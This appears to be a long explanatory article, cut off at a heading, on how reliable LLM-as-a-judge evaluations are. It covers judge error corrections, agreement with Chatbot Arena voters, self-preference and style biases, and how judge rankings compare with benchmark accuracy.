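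Across all 17 runs, only 26.4 percent of prompts kept the same outcome. In one programming example, the candidate's code failed all three tests in the prompt and the reference's code passed them all. In an earlier set of runs in May, the standard setup gave the failing code a decisive win. Judging for accuracy first reversed this verdict, but so did rerunning the standard setup in August.

A 4-point shift doesn't necessarily change the gap between two candidates, since both scores may move together. Yorke tested only one candidate, which isn't enough to show how often that happens. Ayyagari tested ten, which gives better evidence. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on the order of about 8 of the 45 pairs, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 13. On AlpacaEval, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on about one. A length limit cut off some of the Arena-Hard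 answers, which may have increased the disagreement there.

Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings expected from the developers' own product tiers, public rankings and similar evidence. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge. Checking a small lead with a second judge is therefore a stricter test than repeating the run with the same judge. When Yagubyan gave the judges two equivalent prompts with slightly different wording, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

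### Correcting for judge error

All of these checks can come out well while the judge is consistently wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It takes human preferences as the truth and needs two numbers:

- Sensitivity is the share of the candidate's true wins that the judge also calls wins.
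- Specificity is the share of its true losses that the judge also calls losses.

The judge reports a win either when it recognizes a true win or when it mistakes a loss for one. With rates written as fractions,

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

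If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, a candidate that people prefer half the time gets an observed win rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 60 percent. One that people prefer 95 percent of the time gets 0.855 + 0.015 = 87 percent. The observed rate is too high for candidates that people prefer less than 75 percent of the time and too low for those they prefer more often than that.

If the error rates are the same for both candidates, their order doesn't change, but this judge shrinks every gap to 60 percent of its true size. Different error rates can create a gap between models that people rate equally. Suppose people prefer both A and B to the reference 70 percent of the time, but the judge's specificity is 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, perhaps because B's bad answers look more polished. The observed win rates are then 72 percent for A and 75 percent for B.

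With 500 prompts per candidate in independent samples, that false 3-point lead is about 1.1 standard errors, and a careful analyst would ignore it. With 50,000 prompts, it is about 11 standard errors, because the extra prompts reduce the sampling error by a factor of ten but leave the bias at 3 points. Such a bias can arise when a judge prefers its own model family, a preference that Awuni and colleagues measured.

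Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, found the same effect in simulations with several judges of unequal quality. They first fitted an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges as equally reliable. As the number of comparisons grew, its 95 percent intervals narrowed around biased estimates and so contained the true scores less and less often. Adding a parameter for how sharply each judge distinguishes between models restored coverage to about 95 percent. This was a favourable test, because the simulated data came from that same extended model. The parameter also can't detect an error that all the judges share.

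### The correction near the ceiling

Suppose that the same judge reports a win rate of 92 percent. The corrected rate is

(0.92 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.62 / 0.60 = 103 percent.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 would credit even a perfect candidate with only 90 percent of its wins, so any higher observed rate gives an impossible corrected rate of more than 100 percent. When this happens, either the observed rate is high by chance or the sensitivity is wrong for that candidate. Lee and colleagues' software caps the estimate at 100 percent, which hides the problem.

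Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. If a candidate's true win rate is 95 percent, 100 such pairs contain only about five losses. An estimate of specificity from five losses can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. With an observed win rate of 87 percent and a known sensitivity of 0.90, the corrected win rate is 70 percent if the judge gets one of the five losses right, 90 percent if it gets two right and 97 percent if it gets all five right.

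The uncertainty about sensitivity usually does even more damage, although it rests on 95 pairs. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the observed rate over n prompts, θ the true rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The labelled set contains m₁ true wins and m₀ true losses. Near the ceiling, the factor (1 − θ)² makes errors in specificity matter less, while θ² leaves errors in sensitivity almost at full strength. With 500 judged prompts and 100 labelled pairs, the three terms contribute 2.5, 1.7 and 4.9 points, for a total standard error of 5.7 points.

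People could instead label 100 randomly chosen prompts and report the win rate from those labels alone. A third option is the difference estimator used in prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's win rate on all prompts and adds the average of human labels minus judge labels on the prompts people labelled.

| Use of 100 human labels at a true win rate of 95 percent | Standard error |
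|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.2 points |
| Difference estimator, with 500 judged prompts | 3.6 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction, with 500 judged prompts | 5.7 points |

The judge makes the estimate worse here, and judging more prompts wouldn't help. Lee and colleagues derive when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged prompts. A judge that is 95 percent accurate on both wins and losses does so only if the true win rate is between about 6 and 94 percent. A judge that is less than about 85 percent accurate on both never does.

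Unlike the difference estimator, the correction remains valid when the labelled set and the test contain different shares of wins, so evaluators can deliberately collect extra losses. But the judge's error rates on wins and on losses must be the same in both sets. Losses taken from a weaker candidate may be easier to recognize than the few narrow losses of a very strong one, which would make the estimated specificity too high.

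### Results on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on human votes for six older models, each compared with randomly chosen opponents. In each of 100 trials, they used 10 percent of the labelled pairs to estimate the judge's error rates and tested the correction on the rest. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The corrected 95 percent intervals contained the human win rate in 95 to 99 percent of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

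They also checked how often other judges recovered the exact human ranking.

| Judge | Labels used to estimate error rates | Raw win rates | Corrected win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw rankings were nearly always wrong. It harmed GPT-4.1's ranking, which was already mostly right, until more human labels made the estimated error rates precise enough. The human win rates ran from 20.9 to 85.0 percent, and adjacent models were at least 5.8 points apart. Even so, the corrected ranking was exactly right in fewer than half of the trials with only 10 percent of the labels. The method has little chance of correctly ranking models 1 or 2 points apart without far more labels.

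### Testing against a threshold

An evaluator may only need to know whether a model's true failure rate is below a chosen limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. Like Lee and colleagues, they estimate the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set. They then lower the limit to allow for uncertainty in those estimates, which keeps the risk of passing a model that exceeds the original limit close to 5 percent.

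Their formula also applies to win rates if a loss to the reference counts as a failure. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a candidate's true loss rate is below 10 percent, using the same judge, 10,000 judged prompts and 100 human labels. If the true loss rate were exactly 10 percent, the judge would mark 16 percent of the candidate's responses as losses. After the allowance for uncertainty, the candidate passes only if the judge marks fewer than about 10 percent as losses. For a candidate with a true win rate of 95 percent, the judge would mark about 13 percent as losses, so the candidate would pass only about one time in five.

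If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the limit would be 15.4 percent and the same candidate would almost always pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap". With human labels alone, the candidate would pass about 60 percent of the time.

In experiments by Feng and colleagues on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the test did better than human labels alone when the judge was accurate, and worse when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered methods usually outperformed the test, but none matched the version that uses known error rates. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations become less reliable when failures are rare or the labelled set is very small. Both conditions are common for candidates near the ceiling, where a few hundred direct human comparisons can be more informative than thousands of extra judge verdicts.

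## How well do judges agree with human voters?

When a recent judge picks a winner, it chooses the same answer as a Chatbot Arena voter roughly 55 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some judges still rank models almost exactly as voters do, while others produce a ranking little better than chance. Comparing judges with each other doesn't reliably show which ones match voters. Human votes are an imperfect standard because single votes are noisy and voters can miss errors.

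### Verdicts, pairs and rankings

A judge can agree with people about which of two answers is better, about which of two models wins more often, or about the order of a whole list of models. Kendall's tau measures agreement on the list. For single verdicts, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases where the judge and voter agree, and p_e is the share expected if each chose independently at their usual rates. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose a judge and the voters compare 100 pairs of answers.

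| | Voter picks left | Voter picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks left | 48 | 22 |
| Judge picks right | 12 | 18 |

The judge and the human voters agree on 66 of 100 pairs. The voters pick the left answer 60 percent of the time and the judge picks it 70 percent of the time, so they would agree on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 percent of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.66 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.26.

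Kappa alone doesn't show whether a judge ranks two models in the same order as voters, because disagreements can change the order only if they favor one model over the other. Suppose voters prefer model X to model Y in 60 of 100 battles. If a judge also picks X 60 times, but its choices are statistically independent of the voters' choices, kappa is 0 and the judge still puts X first. Now suppose voters prefer X in 52 battles, and the judge agrees with them on 90 but picks Y in all ten of the others. Kappa is then 0.80, but the judge picks X in only 42 battles and puts Y first.

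### The 2023 result and its ceiling

Judges became popular largely because of the agreement Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared six models' answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions. On the first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with these experts 85 percent of the time excluding ties, while two experts agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 percent. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voters 87 percent of the time without ties and 64 percent with them.

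GPT-4 agreed with experts more than they agreed with each other, as a good predictor of the majority should. Suppose each expert independently picks the majority's favourite with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals their observed agreement rate of 0.81 when q is about 0.89. Even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single expert only about 89 percent of the time, so GPT-4's 85 percent was close to the limit.

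Leaving out ties also makes judges that rarely give a clear verdict look better. On the Arena votes, Claude-v1 matched voters 84 percent of the time, nearly as often as GPT-4, but that figure covers only 48 percent of the battles, compared with 63 percent for GPT-4. In the rest, the voter or the judge called a tie, or the judge gave a different verdict when the answers swapped places.

The task was also easy because the models in the study differed widely in quality, from LLaMA-13B, which often failed to follow instructions, to GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people as a judge rose from 70 percent for closely matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones.

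Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 of the MT-Bench comparisons in spring 2026. The judges matched the experts' non-tied votes 79 to 85 percent of the time, so the best did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because Zheng and colleagues also dropped GPT-4's own ties and inconsistent verdicts. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that disagreement among the experts limits how high a judge can score.

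The kappas in the same test were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't explain all of the 34 to 41 point gap between percentage agreement and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. An agreement of 85 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 if chance alone would produce agreement half the time, and 0.78 if it would do so a third of the time. Much of the remaining drop probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out and kappa apparently includes.

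A judge that gives consistent verdicts does not necessarily agree with people. In a study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found that the small open model Qwen 3 8B had one of the highest test–retest reliabilities (0.992) but the worst position bias.

### Five judges on 4,000 Arena battles

The most informative recent audit, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim, November 2026), measures all three levels of agreement on the same battles. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses, prompt and analysis code before collecting the main verdicts.

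They started from a public set of 135,634 Chatbot Arena battles, recorded between April and July 2025. They kept single-turn battles in which the voter had chosen one of the two answers, and selected nine models that had been paired often enough. This gave 4,000 battles for the main analysis, covering 33 of the 36 possible pairs of models, or about 120 battles per pair. Five judges evaluated every battle twice, once in each answer order. If the two verdicts didn't favour the same model, the battle counted as a tie.

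The human votes showed a statistically significant winner for 23 of the 33 pairs. The last column of the table covers these clear pairs. Its second number is how many of them also had a significant winner according to the judge.

| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Pairs ordered differently, of 36 | Same winner as voters on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
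| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 4 | 20 of 21 |

Han and Kim had predicted that judges would disagree with many single votes but still rank the models much as voters did, with a median tau above 0.8. They were right about single votes, where the median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67. GPT-6 Luna put 15 of the 36 pairs of models in a different order from the voters, which is barely better than the average of 18 for a random ranking.

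The kappas are low partly because the votes contained no ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. Judges called ties on 12 to 22 percent of battles. Assuming votes and verdicts were split evenly between left and right, Flash-Lite agreed with voters on about 70 percent of the battles where it picked a winner, Sonnet on 64 percent and Luna on 54 percent.

These figures are far below the 87 percent of 2023, but judges haven't necessarily become worse. All nine models were strong systems from 2025, so many of their answers must have been close in quality. Flash-Lite's 70 percent is about what GPT-4 achieved in 2023 on closely matched models.

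The errors in the judges' rankings were systematic. Voters put the three Claude models in the last three places. Luna scored Claude models 25 percentage points higher than voters did, and Opus and Sonnet scored them 10 and 7 points higher. Half of the 36 pairs match a Claude model with a model from another developer, so this preference could affect much of the ranking. Opus and Sonnet both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

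Haiku and Flash-Lite disagreed with voters about as strongly, but their preferences exaggerated the voters' ranking instead of reversing it. They scored the Claude models 10 to 11 points lower than voters did, and the models from Google and OpenAI, which held the top four places, 10 to 16 points higher. Their high tau may therefore be partly due to this particular set of models, and their win rates would be a poor guide to the size of the gaps between models.

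Exaggeration also makes a judge look efficient. If voters prefer X 60 percent of the time, it takes about 65 votes for a 95 percent chance that X is ahead. If a judge prefers X 75 percent of the time, fewer than ten verdicts are enough. In Han and Kim's resampling test, 25 verdicts from Haiku or Flash-Lite reliably gave the voters' winner on 22 of 23 pairs with a large human gap, whereas 25 human votes did so on only 15. More verdicts don't help when the judge's preference is the opposite of the voters'. Even with up to 100 verdicts, Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to settle on the voters' winner for 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs.

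The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give correctness more weight than presentation, but they didn't test this.

The study has several weaknesses:

- Nine models are too few to measure a ranking precisely. For every judge, the observed tau was within the range that randomly placed disagreements could produce, although the preferences for particular developers suggest that the disagreements weren't random.
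- Han and Kim had registered six judges. They dropped an open-weight model after seeing results from the three Claude judges, because they had not opened the hosting account it needed. They also changed the majority-vote rule at that stage. They disclosed both changes, and the majority vote plays no part in their hypotheses.
- Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly. Its poor result may come from this setting and not from the model itself.
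- The judge prompt was in English, but 37 percent of the battles were in another identified language. The pattern was similar for English battles alone, with taus from 0.11 to 0.94.

### What a second provider's judge adds

Evaluators without human votes often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this practice with the three inexpensive judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite. On the clear pairs, a single judge reached the same conclusion as the voters 80 percent of the time on average, and this rose to 90 percent when two judges agreed.

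All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes.

| Judges | Conclusions on 23 clear pairs | Matching the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Adding Flash-Lite to Haiku didn't help, because the two judges made the same single mistake. Adding Luna to Haiku made the results worse, since it discarded 15 correct conclusions and kept the wrong one. But an evaluator who had started with Luna would have benefited greatly from a second judge. Without human votes, an evaluator can't tell which of these situations applies.

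A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. The majority vote of all five judges ranked the models less accurately than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. Han and Kim also describe *Self-preference of AI judges*, an analysis the Arena team published on 30 September 2026, in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. The judges agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6 percent of the time. Some of these battles included the judge's own answers, which most judges favoured, but self-preference alone can't explain a unanimous verdict among twelve models.

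When judges unanimously disagree with a voter, they may share a bias, or the voter may have made an unusual choice. Han and Kim's data can't distinguish between these explanations either. In the battles where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8 percent of the time, compared with the 3.5 percent expected if their disagreements were independent. A shared bias could explain the excess, but so could unusual votes, because every competent judge will disagree with a voter who prefers an answer that most readers would reject.

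A modest set of human votes would be enough to identify a judge that agrees with voters as rarely as Luna does. If Haiku matches voters on 69 percent of its clear verdicts and Luna on 54 percent, about 165 clear verdicts from each judge give an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant difference. Detecting the difference between Haiku at 69 percent and Flash-Lite at 70 percent would take about 33,000 from each.

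### Modelling the difference between judges and people

Once some human votes are available, a regression can show where a judge departs from them. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, assume that each comparison has a hidden score Z_h for how strongly people prefer one answer. The judge's score is then

Z_judge = β · Z_h + γ · X,

where X holds measurable features such as length, formatting or sentiment. The factor β shows how much the judge exaggerates or understates human preferences, and each γ shows how much extra weight it gives a feature.

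Researchers can't observe Z_h directly. The method, called Bridge, obtains the judge's probability for each verdict, either from the model's output probabilities or by asking it many times. It turns these probabilities into a score, which in the simplest case is the log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer. It then fits a model that predicts the human votes from this score and the features.

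Suppose a judge gives the first answer a 77 percent chance of being better, or log-odds of 1.2. That answer is one unit longer than the other, γ for length is 0.4 and β is 2. The estimated human score is (1.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, so about 60 percent of people would prefer the first answer, a smaller margin than the judge's 77 percent implies.

A γ of zero means that the judge treats a feature as people do, not that it ignores the feature. Length control, by contrast, also removes the part of the length effect that people share. Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with six judges on Chatbot Arena and BigGen Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, and found that the adjusted predictions matched human ratings better and gave more accurate probabilities. Like style control, Bridge assumes that each feature has the same effect for every prompt.

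Arena's AutoEval service uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena reports that this model predicts human preferences 8 to 10 percent more accurately than general-purpose judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models. The gain helps with the ambiguity about unanimous judges, because no training could predict pure noise. Part of the disagreement between judges and voters must therefore come from preferences that voters share but the judges' verdicts don't reflect, though those preferences aren't necessarily good ones.

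### How much human votes can prove

One argument for using human votes as the standard is that chatbots are meant to serve their users, who decide whether an answer was useful to them. For a travel plan or a difficult email, there may be no other test. On Chatbot Arena, people vote on questions they chose themselves, so the prompts don't come from a fixed list that developers can study. Chiang and colleagues promised to release more than 100,000 of the votes, which would let outsiders check judges against them. People also don't share a judge's preference for text from its own model family.

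Arena treats human votes and judge verdicts as different kinds of evidence. In 2025, critics argued that the platform had given a few large developers preferential access, which made it easier for them to tune models to the leaderboard. They also reported that training on Arena's data greatly raised a model's score. Arena replied that the training experiment had used Arena-Hard, which relies on a judge and no human labels, and was "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The reply is fair, but it also implies that Arena-Hard scores are of limited use for predicting the leaderboard.

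The criticism also matters for audits of judges. If some developers have adapted their models to voters' tastes, a judge that ranks those models lower than voters do will look inaccurate, even if the adaptation hasn't made their answers any better.

A single vote is weak evidence about which answer most people would prefer. Suppose each voter in a close battle picks the majority's favourite 70 percent of the time. A judge that always picked that favourite would match single votes only 70 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. On this assumption, Flash-Lite would already be near that limit. The majority of 5 votes would identify the favourite 84 percent of the time, and the majority of 15 votes 95 percent of the time. But each Arena battle has only one vote, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement between judges and voters is noise.

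A leaderboard can be reliable even when single votes are not, because the noise in them averages out over many battles. Even so, the leading models are now hard to separate. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 1,527 points to 1,520 in mid-November, and the models ranked seventh to tenth were within 2 points of each other. A 7-point lead means an expected win rate of 51 percent, and it takes about 9,600 direct votes to bring the margin of error down to 1 percentage point. Han and Kim's clear pairs had human win rates of roughly 59 percent or more, so a judge's success on them is weak evidence that it can order the models at the top of a leaderboard.

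More votes don't remove preferences that most voters share. Scale AI found strong preferences for length and formatting among its own users, and style control only partly removes them. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, argues in a blog post that longer answers can seem better just because they contain more facts. If a judge has the same weakness, it will pick the padded answer as voters do and the audit will count this as a success, so high agreement can mean that the judge shares voters' mistakes.

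Goedecke also doubts that people can recognize a model more intelligent than themselves, since they may mistake an answer they don't understand for nonsense, or nonsense for such an answer. This matters less for everyday requests, where users know what they wanted, than for a long proof or a large program.

A judge can agree with voters less often as it becomes more accurate. Suppose that voters choose an attractive answer with an unnoticed error in 20 of 100 battles and choose correctly in the other 80. A judge that catches every error agrees with them 80 percent of the time, while one that misses the same errors agrees 100 percent of the time. In the 2023 study, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4's reasoning to experts who had disagreed with its judgment. The experts called the judgment reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 percent. Some had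 probably made a mistake, though people can also abandon a correct answer after reading a persuasive explanation.

Norman and colleagues' results suggest that judges that agree with people about equally well can still differ in how well they identify correct answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench, at 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457. But on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, their kappas were 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

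## Do judge rankings match accuracy where the right answers are known?

Judge rankings often match accuracy closely when the models clearly differ. A judge can rank such models in nearly the right order without the answer key, and sometimes without knowing most of the answers. The match is less certain when models are close in accuracy, when tasks are open-ended, or when developers have trained a model to score well with judges. Two papers, from 2024 and 2026, reach opposite conclusions about how much judges reward correctness, mainly because they tested different conditions.

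### Five benchmarks without the answer key

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, used five benchmarks with known answers: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from most multiple-choice questions, so models had to write out their answers. A single-letter answer would have given the judge almost no style to react to.

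Remeli and Hardt drew pairs of models' answers at random, with no reference model. The judge saw a question and two answers, and picked the one it was more confident was correct. They collected between 5,000 and 115,000 verdicts per benchmark, fitted Bradley–Terry scores to them, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking by accuracy. The table shows Kendall's tau for four of their five judges.

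| Benchmark | Models | Pairs in the wrong order, GPT-OSS 20B | Tau, GPT-OSS 20B | Tau, o3 | Tau, Phi-4 | Tau, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 4 of 66 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 4 of 45 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K | 27 | 26 of 351 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 6 of 78 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 12 of 55 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

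With GPT-OSS 20B, the main judge, Spearman's correlation was above 0.9 on the first four benchmarks. The abstract of *Correct Looks Better* gives that figure for all five, which can't be right for SimpleQA. One of the paper's charts shows 11 of the 55 SimpleQA model pairs (20 percent) in the wrong order, and the tau in its appendix implies 12. With that many errors among 11 models, Spearman's correlation can't exceed about 0.86. Remeli and Hardt's conference slides also give a tau above 0.79 for all benchmarks, but 0.79 is the average.

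The most surprising result is on SimpleQA. GPT-OSS 20B answers only 4.9 percent of the questions correctly, yet it ordered about 80 percent of the model pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Other weak judges did much worse. Phi-4, which answers 4.5 percent of the questions correctly, ordered 58 percent of the pairs correctly, and Gemma 3 27B, which answers 9.6 percent correctly, ordered 62 percent.

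### How a judge can rank models that know more than it does

A small advantage on the pairs that matter is enough. Suppose model A's accuracy is g percentage points higher than model B's. When exactly one of their answers is correct, the judge picks it with probability q, and otherwise it guesses. Then

A's win rate = 50 + g × (q − 0.5).

On SimpleQA, the best model was about 49 points more accurate than the worst. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 70 percent of the time when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise favors each model equally often. The best model would then win about 60 percent of its comparisons with the worst. If the judge picked the correct answer only 55 percent of the time, the win rate would fall to 52.5 percent, but with enough questions the judge would still rank the two models correctly. A judge might do better than chance even on questions it can't answer,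 by rejecting an implausible response.

Remeli and Hardt also had judges mark each answer separately as correct, incorrect or not attempted. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge on SimpleQA, this direct grading put 21 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order, nearly twice as many as the comparisons did. With o3, which answers 59.3 percent of SimpleQA correctly, direct grading worked better than comparisons (a tau of 0.96 against 0.82).

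Phi-4's direct grades gave a tau of −0.48, so its ranking was closer to the reverse of the true one. It marked 77 percent of unattempted questions as incorrect. This penalized models that declined to answer, whereas the accuracy ranking counted only attempted questions.

### The echo experiment

In about 58 percent of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide the verdict. Style and self-preference could have distorted the ranking in those cases, but adding length, formatting and shared model family to the Bradley–Terry fit barely changed how closely the ranking matched accuracy, except on MMLU-Pro, where the match improved modestly.

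These pairs even helped rank the models. When Remeli and Hardt used only them, the average tau fell from 0.80 to 0.68, still far above chance. Using only pairs with exactly one correct answer cut the share of misordered models from 7.4 to 3.4 percent on GSM8K and from 7.7 to 3.8 percent on BIG-Bench Hard.

Part of the explanation is a fault that Remeli and Hardt call echo. A model gives its final answer but keeps going, either repeating itself or inventing another question and answering it. On BIG-Bench Hard, a language model detected echo in 65 percent of answers. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 97.8 percent for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Since answers with echo were more often wrong, a judge that penalizes echo tends to rank weak models lower, even on questions they answer correctly.

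To test whether echo itself changes verdicts, the researchers took 500 pairs in which neither answer had it. They added it to one answer by appending the question and answer three more times, then asked o3 to judge again. o3 chose answer A in 65 percent of the original pairs and in 29 percent when A had the echo, a drop of 36 points. When B had the echo, o3 chose A in 81 percent. The slides report a drop from 81 to 29 percent, which is the 52-point difference (95 percent interval 46 to 57) between adding echo to B and adding it to A.

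On 108 pairs with exactly one correct answer, the difference was only 7 points, with an interval from a 21-point penalty to a 6-point benefit. Correctness seems to outweigh echo when the judge can identify the correct answer, though the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The added repetition was also very obvious, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtler features of style.

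Echo is a useful cue only if some of the models produce it. It would do little to help rank polished chat models, which rarely repeat themselves in this way.

### SOS-Bench and the contrary result

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, concluded that judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy and safety. They built SOS-Bench, a set of 152,380 test items, from 19 existing benchmarks with known answers. It separately scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety as proxies for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness.

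They compared these scores with Arena-Hard results for small models based on Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning on larger sets of example answers tended to raise all three SOS-Bench scores, but Arena-Hard scores didn't follow this pattern. The contrast was sharper after direct preference optimization (DPO). Each table cell gives the scores before and after DPO for a model first trained on the dataset named.

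| First training dataset | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Magpie model gained 22.8 points on Arena-Hard while its knowledge score fell by 1.8 points. The knowledge scores have margins of error of 0.5 points, so the losses are probably real. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. UltraChat's safety result is unclear because another table in the paper gives a score of 46.8 after DPO, which would be a fall rather than a small gain.

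Despite these results, the judge may have been right to prefer the tuned models, because a model can lose a little knowledge and still answer requests much better. But the Arena-Hard gain is not a gain in knowledge.

A second comparison covered eight leading models. Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. The paper's abstract says that judge preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures, which is too strong for this comparison. With eight models, the 95 percent interval around 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9.

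### Which criteria drive the score

Feuer and colleagues also changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Across four judges, the models' overall scores had these average correlations with the scores on each criterion:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
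| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Correctness also has a high correlation, so this result doesn't prove that style decides everything. In a factor analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, style, correctness and completeness all loaded at about 0.8 on a single factor. The judge may have formed a general impression and then rated all three to match. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) also notes that judges often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

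The researchers therefore deliberately added faults to one model's answers, which is a better test of cause and effect. Making the tone sarcastic lowered the model's score by 96 percent, and compressing the answers lowered it by 63 percent. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13 percent, and making the vocabulary repetitive lowered it by 8 percent.

However, the faults differ greatly in size. The sarcastic version mocks the user throughout, while the paper's example of a wrong answer changes only one sentence in a page of advice on building a chatbot, so that it recommends formatting data inconsistently. A reader could easily miss this change, and so could GPT-4o-mini, the small model used as the judge. The test shows that this judge let factual errors through, but not how it would weigh an error it had noticed.

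A follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), tested how well judges' ratings on the five criteria predict their overall verdicts. The ratings left 26 percent of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90 percent for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. Correlations between most criteria exceeded 0.93. The paper calls such rankings "largely noise", but unexplained variation isn't necessarily noise, because a judge could consistently reward a quality that the five criteria leave out or weigh the criteria differently from one prompt to the next.

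### How both findings can hold

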